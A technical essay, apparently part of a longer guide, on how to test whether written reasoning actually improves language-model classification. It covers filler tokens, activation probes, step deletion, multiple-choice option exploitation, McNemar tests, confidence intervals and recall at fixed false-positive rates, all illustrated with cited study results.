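The content of the filler made little difference. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin text. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

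With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Filler recovered about 6 of the 45 points between direct answers and reasoning. The model could do some extra computation without writing it out, but most of the gain required written reasoning. This result fits the account by He and colleagues, since filler adds positions to a forward pass without adding layers. Greenblatt notes that the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler may help with little else.

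The Gemini 3 Pro result shows why a single type of filler is a poor control. Filler lowered the model's arithmetic score by 21 points, while repeating the problem raised it by 15, so an evaluator who tried only filler would have concluded that extra tokens don't help this model. Repetition may work better because the model processes each word using only the text before it, so a second copy lets it use the end of the problem when processing the beginning. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's thinking, so an evaluator would also want to check whether the model wrote hidden reasoning in any of these conditions.

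Greenblatt had to build a new set of competition problems because Opus 4.5 already scored 80–90% with direct answers on well-known ones, including MATH. Its success on those problems was unrelated to their difficulty, which strongly suggests that it remembered the answers. Memorised answers are latent knowledge too, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can solve a new problem.

### Finding the answer before the model writes it

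Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model using a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the output from the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce). If a probe can predict the label before the model has written any reasoning, the activations must already contain some information about that label. Evaluators can test the same idea without examining the activations by forcing an answer, which means cutting the reasoning short and having the model choose a label immediately.

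In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, they had a separate language model read each partial chain of thought and identify which answer, if any, the text had reached.

On a corrected version of MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the reader model could identify it only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near the 25% expected from guessing and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The difference makes sense because many MMLU questions mainly require recalling a fact, while GPQA questions more often need several steps.

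Boppana and colleagues quantified this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means that information appeared in the model's activations and in its text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

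These probes predict the model's own final answer, which may be wrong. Boppana and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment on early stopping. They stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Sometimes the early answer is wrong and the reasoning corrects it. On one question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the text mentioned the difference between the versions.

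The result also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start, while the probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance. One model can therefore recall an answer that another has to work out in the text.

On harder mathematics, forced answers give little sign of early knowledge. He and colleagues cut short Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students:

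| Share of the reasoning kept | Forced answer correct | Kept text already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

At each point, the correct answer had already appeared in the model's text for slightly more problems than the model answered correctly. With no reasoning, it solved none.

### Probes on two-label tasks

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran probes on tasks closer to the returns benchmark. They gave five small models four two-label tasks and read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They report the probes' performance as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

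| Task | Direct | Reasoning first | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement anachronistic? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is the behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was worse at predicting the answer in advance on tasks that gained more from reasoning. On the logic task, its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88 for all five models, so their answers there seem to have depended more on what they wrote.

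On the sports task, the model may have knowledge that its direct answers don't fully use. The probe could predict most final answers before the reasoning began, yet reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots on 50 items that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, it changed its answer on 52% of them, about the rate expected from random guessing. However, an AUC of 0.956 leaves some answers unpredicted, and those could account for much of the 11-point gain. A probe trained to predict the correct label would test the idea more directly. If it clearly beat the direct answers on new items, the model would have usable information that its direct answers didn't reflect. The evaluator would also have to check that the probe hadn't learned the task from its training labels.

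Cox and colleagues also tested whether what the probes had found affects the answer. They pushed the models' activations, as the models wrote, in the direction the probe associated with the opposite label. This changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave a wrong label consistent with that claim.

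The reasoning can still change an early answer, though. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning on the anachronism task, every model changed more than half of its correct answers, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is absent. Boppana and colleagues first tried linear probes that read one token at a time, and these probes performed near chance. Only probes that combined information from many tokens worked. Forced answers can also miss knowledge, because a reasoning model may perform badly when interrupted in a way that wasn't part of its training. In the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers fell behind the probes as the reasoning went on.

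### Removing one step at a time

Probes need access to a model's activations, which commercial providers don't usually offer. Basu and Chakraborty propose a test that needs only the model's text. They split a chain of thought into sentences, delete one, and ask the model for its answer again, given the item and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that produce the original answer when shown alone with the item.

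They combine necessity with the gain from reasoning first and describe three patterns:

| Pattern | Gain from reasoning | Necessity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | Nemotron-Ultra on GSM8K: +43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | DeepSeek-V3.2 on GSM8K: +55 points, 4% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews: −1 point, 11% |

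They argue that in the scaffolding pattern, the structure of the reasoning helps but the individual steps are interchangeable. In the decoration pattern, the model can reach its answer without the reasoning.

The decoration pattern fits latent knowledge well when the direct score is already high. The scaffolding pattern is much less convincing, because redundant steps look unnecessary even if the model uses them. For example, a chain of thought about a film might mention terrible acting, a dull plot and wasted money. Each point suggests a negative label, so removing any one of them would not change the label.

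Basu and Chakraborty reply with a calculation. If a model has k independent routes to the answer, they say, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, from which they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, an implausible number. But the inequality runs the other way:

necessity ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/necessity = 1/0.001 = 1,000

This allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. With two complete routes, removing any one sentence leaves at least one of them intact, so necessity could be zero.

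Even if there is only one route, the test can miss a step the model needed, because it deletes the step after the model has already used it. If the kettle response gives the 22 days and the 28 days in separate sentences, deleting the 22 still leaves a sentence that says the return came after 28 days. The label therefore stays VALID, although the model may have needed the 22 to get to 28.

In experiments by He and colleagues, shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, on benchmarks where erasing the chain lowered it by more than 50. Once the text states the answer, the model only has to find it. A fairer test would delete a step and have the model rewrite everything after it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using 100 new continuations to estimate how much a sentence matters.

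Some of the necessity scores also look like measurement errors. Basu and Chakraborty present o4-mini's results on film reviews, a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, as the clearest case of genuine reasoning. But with two labels, a model that lost all the relevant information and guessed would change its answer only about half the time. The test calls may often have returned no readable label, which the program then counted as a change.

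Kimi-K2.5, by contrast, scored only 2% on GSM8K when answering directly, but when given a problem and a single sentence of its earlier reasoning, it recovered its answer 90.9% of the time. It may have solved the problem again from scratch during the test, which would also explain why deleting a sentence almost never changed its answer.

### What each result supports

| Result | Reading it supports | Main caution |
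|---|---|---|
| A better label-only prompt closes most of the gap | Latent knowledge | Rule out extraction failures and hidden reasoning first |
| Filler or repetition closes part of the gap (Opus 4.5: 45% to 51%, against 91% with reasoning) | Some silent computation, but mostly reasoning in the text | Filler can lower accuracy, so try repetition too |
| Dots, or reasoning after the answer, score the same as direct answers (GSM8K in 2022) | Reasoning in the text | A newer model may be able to do more silently |
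| Erasing the reasoning returns accuracy to chance (five shuffled objects) | Reasoning in the text | The model may have failed to learn a silent method that exists |
| Probes and forced answers are accurate from the start (MMLU) | Latent knowledge | The early answer may be wrong |
| Probes and forced answers start near chance and improve gradually (GPQA Diamond) | Reasoning in the text | A weak probe or an abrupt interruption can miss knowledge |
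| Removing a step changes the answer | The model uses the text | Check that the test calls returned readable labels |
| Removing a step changes nothing | Neither reading by itself | The step may be redundant, or later sentences may already contain its result |

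## When the gain comes from the answer options

Reasoning can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark even if it doesn't help the model answer the same questions with no options listed. For example, an item might ask which number satisfies x³ + 2x = 20.625 and offer 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A model can answer without solving the equation by substituting each option until it finds that 2.5 gives 15.625 + 5 = 20.625. It can also rule out 3.5 and 4.5, because 3.5³ alone is about 43, and then guess between the other two with a 50% chance of being right. If it tries to solve the equation and wrongly gets 2.3, it can still pick the nearest option, 2.5.

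These are all forms of option exploitation, and most of them take several written steps. A model that answers directly has little opportunity to use them, so some of the gain from reasoning first may come from exploiting the answer options.

### Measuring the effect

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH. They varied whether the model saw the answer options and whether it reasoned before or after seeing them.

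| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Open question | Reasons, then answers in its own words |
| Question with options | Sees both, reasons, then picks a letter |
| Options only | Reasons and picks a letter without seeing the question |
| Options last | Reasons about the question, then sees the options and picks a letter |
| "None of the above" | Works as in the formats with options, but this choice replaces one of them |

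In the last format, "none of the above" replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest, so it was correct as often as any other option.

Let A_MC be a model's accuracy when it reasons with the options in view, and A_FT its accuracy on the open question. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

For four options, 80% accuracy with them and 60% without, this gives

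E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

or 10 points. The same formula can be written as A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]. The part in square brackets is the score of a model that solves the same items as before and guesses on the others. In the example, guessing on the unsolved 40% accounts for 10 of the 20 points between the two scores, and E is the other 10. Elimination alone could produce those, because a model that rules out two wrong options on every unsolved item would score 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 80%.

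Exploitation (E) can't exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k, so the better a model does on open questions, the lower its maximum E. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.34% of the open questions correctly, which limits its E to about 17 points with four options. A low E is therefore weak evidence that a strong model ignores the options.

The measure also depends on how strictly the evaluator grades open answers, because each correct answer the grader rejects lowers A_FT and raises E. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar found an extreme case on EgoSchema, a video benchmark with five options, in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with the options and 22.6% without them when a language model graded its open answers. When another model matched the same answers to the closest option, the score was 73.9%. Matching can turn a vague answer into a correct one, so the true figure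 is uncertain, but most of the 58-point gap depended on the grading.

### How much the options add

In experiments by Raman and colleagues, all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. With the options, nearly every model also scored higher than its open-ended score plus the expected benefit of guessing. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

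More recent models also gain from the options. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 atmospheric-science problems, once with four options and once with an instruction to write a program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter 94.5% of the time, but only 61.9% of its computed answers were within 20% of the correct value. After a correction for guessing, six models scored 20 to 39 points higher with options.

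Errors in the answer key caused some of that gap, and it shrank to 12–27 points when Ran and colleagues removed the faulty items. They correct for guessing differently, but for four options, multiplying their figures by 0.75 converts them to E, which makes the remaining gap about 9 to 20 points. Models often repeated the wrong value they had computed without the options, then chose the nearest option. Some responses stated that the computed value wasn't listed.

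### Hiding or changing the options

Raman and colleagues recommend separating reasoning from answer selection and reporting both. Non-reasoning models can reason about the question before they see the options, then reply with a single letter. Scores from this format were a good guide to performance on open-ended questions. The format works less well for reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear.

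Piercy and colleagues had three AI agents search videos for evidence and showed them the answer options only for the final choice. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, their accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than that of agents that had the options throughout. The options did little to improve the search, and most of their benefit came when the agent chose its answer.

The second recommendation is to write questions that make sense without their options and to define a correct open answer for each. Many existing questions don't meet these requirements because they ask "which of the following" or have several good answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) kept fewer than half of the questions they reviewed from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They then had a language model compare each open answer with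 the reference answer, and its verdicts agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On the GPQA Diamond questions they kept, accuracy fell by more than 20% without options, and some models changed rank.

Raman and colleagues also warn against relying on harder wrong options. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. Yet reasoning models that saw only the options, without the question, did better on MMLU-Pro, relative to guessing, than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

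Adding "none of the above" reduces exploitation of the options, but models can be biased toward or against the phrase itself. When it replaced some of the options in the options-only format, the lead of reasoning models over non-reasoning models fell from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and their reasoning often treated the item as a trick question. Other models seem to avoid the phrase. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced every correct answer with a similar phrase, and some models scored well below chance. A lower score in this format can therefore reflect bias about the phrase as well as dependence on the options.

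### Answering without the question

To test whether a benchmark's options give away the answers, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%. Without this training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. The trained model's scores show how much information the options contain, but a model without the training may use less of it.

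Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested whether reasoning helps models use information in the answer options. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks with and without reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models saw the whole item, and in 15 when they saw only the options.

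Some methods in the models' reasoning were shallow. One item asked what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction and listed a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

Other methods required real knowledge. Models recalled facts, rejected false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. So a high options-only score is a reason to inspect the items, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge they test. The model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what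 led to its choice.

The legal study *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found little sign that reasoning drives options-only success. It used four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges and first removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer without the question. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right with the question hidden. On a sample of 400, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced these results:

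| Setting | Options only | Question and options | Output tokens, options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.3% | 73.8% | 4 |
| Extended thinking allowed | 34.3% | 78.5% | 59 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 38.8% | 80.5% | 619 |

Allowing extended thinking made no difference to the options-only score, but the model wrote so little that this is a weak test. The step-by-step prompt, which is a better test, raised accuracy by a statistically significant 6.7 points with the question (p = 0.001) and by 4.5 points without it, which was not significant (p = 0.139). The gains are similar in size, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit from reasoning about the options alone.

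Reasoning is still neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. Sonnet 4.6 beat chance with a four-token answer, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,363 tokens per item and scored 23.1%. This conclusion applies only to what a model can infer from the options alone. Working backwards, as in the equation example, also requires the question, so an options-only test cannot detect it.

Options-only scores also need a correction for answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the legal questions, apparently above chance, but it answered A on 92% of them, and A was correct 29% of the time.

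### When options lower the score

Answer options can also mislead a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* removed the options from HiToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark with stories about who saw an object being moved.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

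According to the study, the reasoning models improved without answer options because they followed the story step by step instead of looking for reasons to support the listed answers. The study also concludes that the non-reasoning model depended heavily on the options. But the HiToM items printed in the paper have 15 options each, and with that many, guessing on items the model couldn't otherwise answer would account for 3.3 of the 4.7 points it lost without the options.

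Response length may explain part of the reasoning models' improvement. The study capped responses at 2,048 tokens where it could, and many of DeepSeek-R1's errors came in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,048 tokens. If checking 15 options made the reasoning longer, more responses would have reached the cap. In a separate test that kept the options, stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score to 70.6%, more than removing the options did.

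Answer options seem to help more often than they mislead, at least on the audio questions in *LongAudioSpan* (2026). Five commercial models answered the same questions with and without options. In 19% of cases, a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% it succeeded only without them. The comparison excluded the open answers that were partly correct, about 39% of all open answers.

### Finding the options' share of a gain

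E measures how much the options help a model that reasons. It doesn't measure how much of the gain from reasoning first comes from the options, because a model can exploit them in a direct answer too. That takes four scores, as in this invented example with k = 4:

| | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Open question | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
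| Exploitation (E) | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |

A 20-point improvement on the open question should add only 15 points with four options, because the model would already have guessed a quarter of those items correctly. The other 10 points of the 25-point gain come from better use of the options. This comparison requires the same items in both rows and the same grader for the open answers in both columns.

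### When the options belong to the task

The concern matters most when a benchmark lists possible answers and the real task doesn't. Raman and colleagues cite a study of user conversations with ChatGPT in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

A gain from the answer options isn't a concern when the real task is to choose from a fixed set of labels. A returns filter always has to choose between VALID and INVALID, and a spam filter between "spam" and "not spam". The labels are the same for every item, so the list gives no clue to any particular answer, and without it the model would have no defined task. A model that has to assign one of 27 emotions can also legitimately compare the labels and rule some out.

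Some systems choose from a list that changes with each item, such as a tool that picks the best of five search results. Elimination is useful there too, but the benchmark's wrong options should come from the same search system, because wrong options written by an examiner may be easier to spot.

Even with fixed labels, a model can exploit clues in how someone wrote the items, such as the inclusion of two dates in the kettle example. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing on real orders, where both dates appear whether or not they affect the label.

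## Testing the difference and choosing the metric

A gain is worth explaining only if it is larger than luck would produce. An evaluator therefore has to compare each score with chance, then test the difference between the two prompts. The choice of metric also matters, because reasoning can raise accuracy and still make a classifier less useful.

### Is the score at chance?

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) shows that guessing uniformly among k labels scores 1/k on average, even if some labels are more common. But when labels are unbalanced, the score to beat is the majority-label baseline, such as the 70% in the earlier spam example.

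A chance-corrected score puts benchmarks with different baselines on one scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 with two balanced labels, 0.67 with four, and 0.17 on the spam benchmark.

Accuracy on a sample of N items has a standard error of

SE = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N)

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 50% on 100 items, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. That result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 58%. To show that a model is within 5 points of chance, an evaluator would need about 385 items even if the score came out at exactly 50%.

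The usual interval is too narrow on small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right even receives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an accuracy of p is

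(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

This gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 40.4% to 59.6% for 50 out of 100.

These formulas assume the items are independent. If several items are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

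### Testing two prompts on the same items

Suppose a model labels 200 returns items under both prompts, with these results:

| | Justified answer right | Justified answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| Direct answer wrong | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The direct prompt scores 104/200, or 52%, and the justified prompt scores 150/200, or 75%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, checks whether luck could explain the difference. It uses only the 74 items on which one prompt was right and the other wrong. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of those items would be equally likely to favour either prompt, and they would split about 37 to 37. The statistic is

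χ² = (60 − 14)² / (60 + 14) = 2,116 / 74 ≈ 28.6

If the two prompts were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 28.6 about once in ten million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The test doesn't give the size of the gain, so the evaluator should also calculate an interval for it. The standard error of the paired difference is

√((74/200 − 0.23²) / 200) ≈ 0.040

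or 4.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 31 points.

Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 4.7 points. Pairing reduces it because some items are harder than others under either prompt. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and subtracting one result from the other on each item cancels much of that effect. Without pairing, each prompt would need about 276 items to reach the same precision.

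Pairing helps only modestly in this example because many of the direct answers are probably lucky guesses, and a lucky guess under one prompt doesn't make success under the other more likely. Pairing helps more when the two prompts usually get the same items right and wrong. Suppose that 136 items are right under both prompts, 4 only under the direct prompt and 14 only under the justified one, so the scores are 70% and 75%. McNemar's test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompts are equally accurate) of 0.018. Ignoring the pairing gives 0.26, and the evaluator would miss the gain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that ignoring pairing more than doubles the estimated uncertainty when two models are each about 50% accurate and disagree on 10% of items.

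The first table also shows that a score near chance doesn't have to come from random answers. The direct answer was right 60% of the time (90 of 150) when the justified answer was right, but only 28% of the time (14 of 50) when the justified answer was wrong. Coin flips would be right about half the time in both groups. The model may have some knowledge that it partly uses when answering directly, but a preference for the same label under both prompts could also produce this pattern. Repeating the comparison separately for VALID and INVALID items would help distinguish these explanations.

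McNemar's test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it to compare two scoring methods for the same model. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against that version and the exact version because both miss real differences too often. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the 14-to-4 split, the exact p-value is 0.031 and the mid-p value is 0.019. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they are looking only for losses. Reasoning can help or hurt, so a two-sided test is better for comparing prompts.

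An evaluator can estimate the required number of items in advance. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

N ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gain to detect and d is the share of items on which the prompts differ in correctness. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 620 items if the prompts differ on 20% of them. For a 20-point gain with 37% disagreement, about 65 items are enough.

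Testing many models or prompts also produces more false positives. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine models on MMLU and, after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant.

### Picking the best of ten prompts

Suppose a model guesses every label on a balanced two-label benchmark of 100 items, and an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score. If F(m) is the probability that the model gets at most m items right with one prompt, the probability that it gets at most m right with every prompt is F(m)¹⁰. From this, Yauney and Mimno calculate that the expected best score is 57.5%.

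A single guesser gets 58 or more right about 7% of the time, but the best of ten guessers reaches 58 about half the time. If the evaluator picks the best of ten justified prompts and compares it with a single direct prompt, reasoning will appear to add 7.5 points even though the model is guessing with both kinds of prompt.

Yauney and Mimno tested how often this matters with six small models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of worked examples. Of the 255 results above the ordinary chance level, 56 (22%) fell below the expected best score of the same number of random guessers.

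An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on the tuning items and running it only once on the held-out evaluation set. A guesser's expected score on that set is 50% again, however many prompts the evaluator tried on the tuning items. Trying another prompt after seeing the held-out score would bring the bias back.

If no held-out items are available, the evaluator can compare the best score with the best-of-ten baseline. To keep the risk of mistaking guessing for ability below 5%, the best of ten prompts must get at least 64 out of 100 right, compared with 59 for a single prompt. This threshold assumes that the ten sets of guesses are independent. One model's answers under similar prompts often overlap, so the true threshold may be lower. More items also reduce the effect of chance. With 1,000 items, the best of 10,000 guessers would have an expected score below 57.5%.

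### What repeated runs can and cannot tell

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the benchmark using one set of questions when another would have been equally suitable.

Running the benchmark several times reveals only prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each model repeats its own answers on every run, so its score never varies, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the models' order. The spread between runs is therefore not a sufficient margin of error unless the evaluator cares only about those particular questions.

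Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question then reduces the variance of the score by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The Wharton report ran each question 25 times, which does not reduce the data noise from having only 198 questions.

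Averaging is especially useful in paired comparisons, where Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two sources of noise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, pairing or averaging alone lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from about 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

To analyse repeated runs, the evaluator averages each item's results under each prompt, then subtracts one average from the other. The standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of items. With five runs on 200 items, N is still 200, because five answers to the same question are not independent evidence about other questions. McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result per item under each prompt, so it doesn't apply to the averages.

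Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives the likelier answer and scores 75%. A better way to remove prediction noise from direct answers is to score each item by the probability of the correct label, if the provider makes that probability available, while reasoned answers need repeated sampling to reduce the noise.

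Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't remove all the noise. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which rounding errors in the computation changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

### When higher accuracy hides a loss

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a safety filter that blocks too many harmless messages is unusable. Its operator may therefore limit the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks. The useful measure is then recall at that limit, which is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks.

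Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues measured how reasoning affects this in *Reasoning's Razor* (October 2025). They tested models on detecting unsafe text and hallucinations, defined here as answers that the supplied documents do not support. They ran each model with reasoning off and on. In both conditions, they supplied the opening of the label field and read the probabilities of the two possible labels.

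Accuracy came from flagging every item with a probability of "unsafe" above 50%. To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate, they raised that threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of safe items. A version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for safety classification produced these averages across nine test sets:

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
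| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| AUC | 0.884 | 0.855 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but cut recall at the strictest false-alarm limit by almost two-thirds. Suppose the filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. At the 50% threshold with reasoning on, it would catch about 77 of the unsafe messages but also flag about 1,500 safe ones. If false alarms were limited to 99, it would catch about 14 unsafe messages with reasoning on and 40 with reasoning off.

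Chegini and colleagues argue that the loss occurs because reasoning pushes the model's confidence to the extremes. They stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the label probabilities. For one safe message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. By the end of its reasoning, a model can assign probabilities near 100% to wrong answers as well as correct ones. With reasoning off, more of its mistakes had moderate probabilities, so a higher threshold could exclude them.

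Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the classifier ranks the items, so it falls when safe items rank among the highest, but extreme probabilities alone don't lower it. In an invented example with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe items, a reasoning classifier gives 50 safe items and 850 unsafe ones the same probability of 99.9%, and all the others a probability near zero. Its accuracy is 90%. A 1% false-positive limit requires excluding at least 40 of the 50 safe items, but no threshold can do that and keep most of the 850 unsafe ones, because all 900 are tied. A direct classifier with lower accuracy can have much higher recall at the same limit if few safe items rank near the top.

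The ranking results also cast doubt on part of the accuracy gain. AUC, the ranking measure Cox and colleagues used for their probes, was lower with reasoning on. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. The direct classifier ranked the items better, so the 50% threshold was probably a poor choice for it. Choosing a separate threshold for each condition on tuning items would show how much of the accuracy gain remains.

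The loss of recall was common but not universal. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 70.6% of hallucinations in CovidQA at the 1% limit with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off. With reasoning on, its false alarm rate on that dataset was only 2.4% even at the 50% threshold.

On CovidQA, averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues describe the average as consistently matching or beating the better mode, but their safety results include an exception. Qwen2.5-32B's recall was 24.1% with reasoning on, 36.1% with it off and 33.0% with the two combined. The combination had the highest accuracy, 82.2%, so it can still be a good compromise for an operator who can run both modes.

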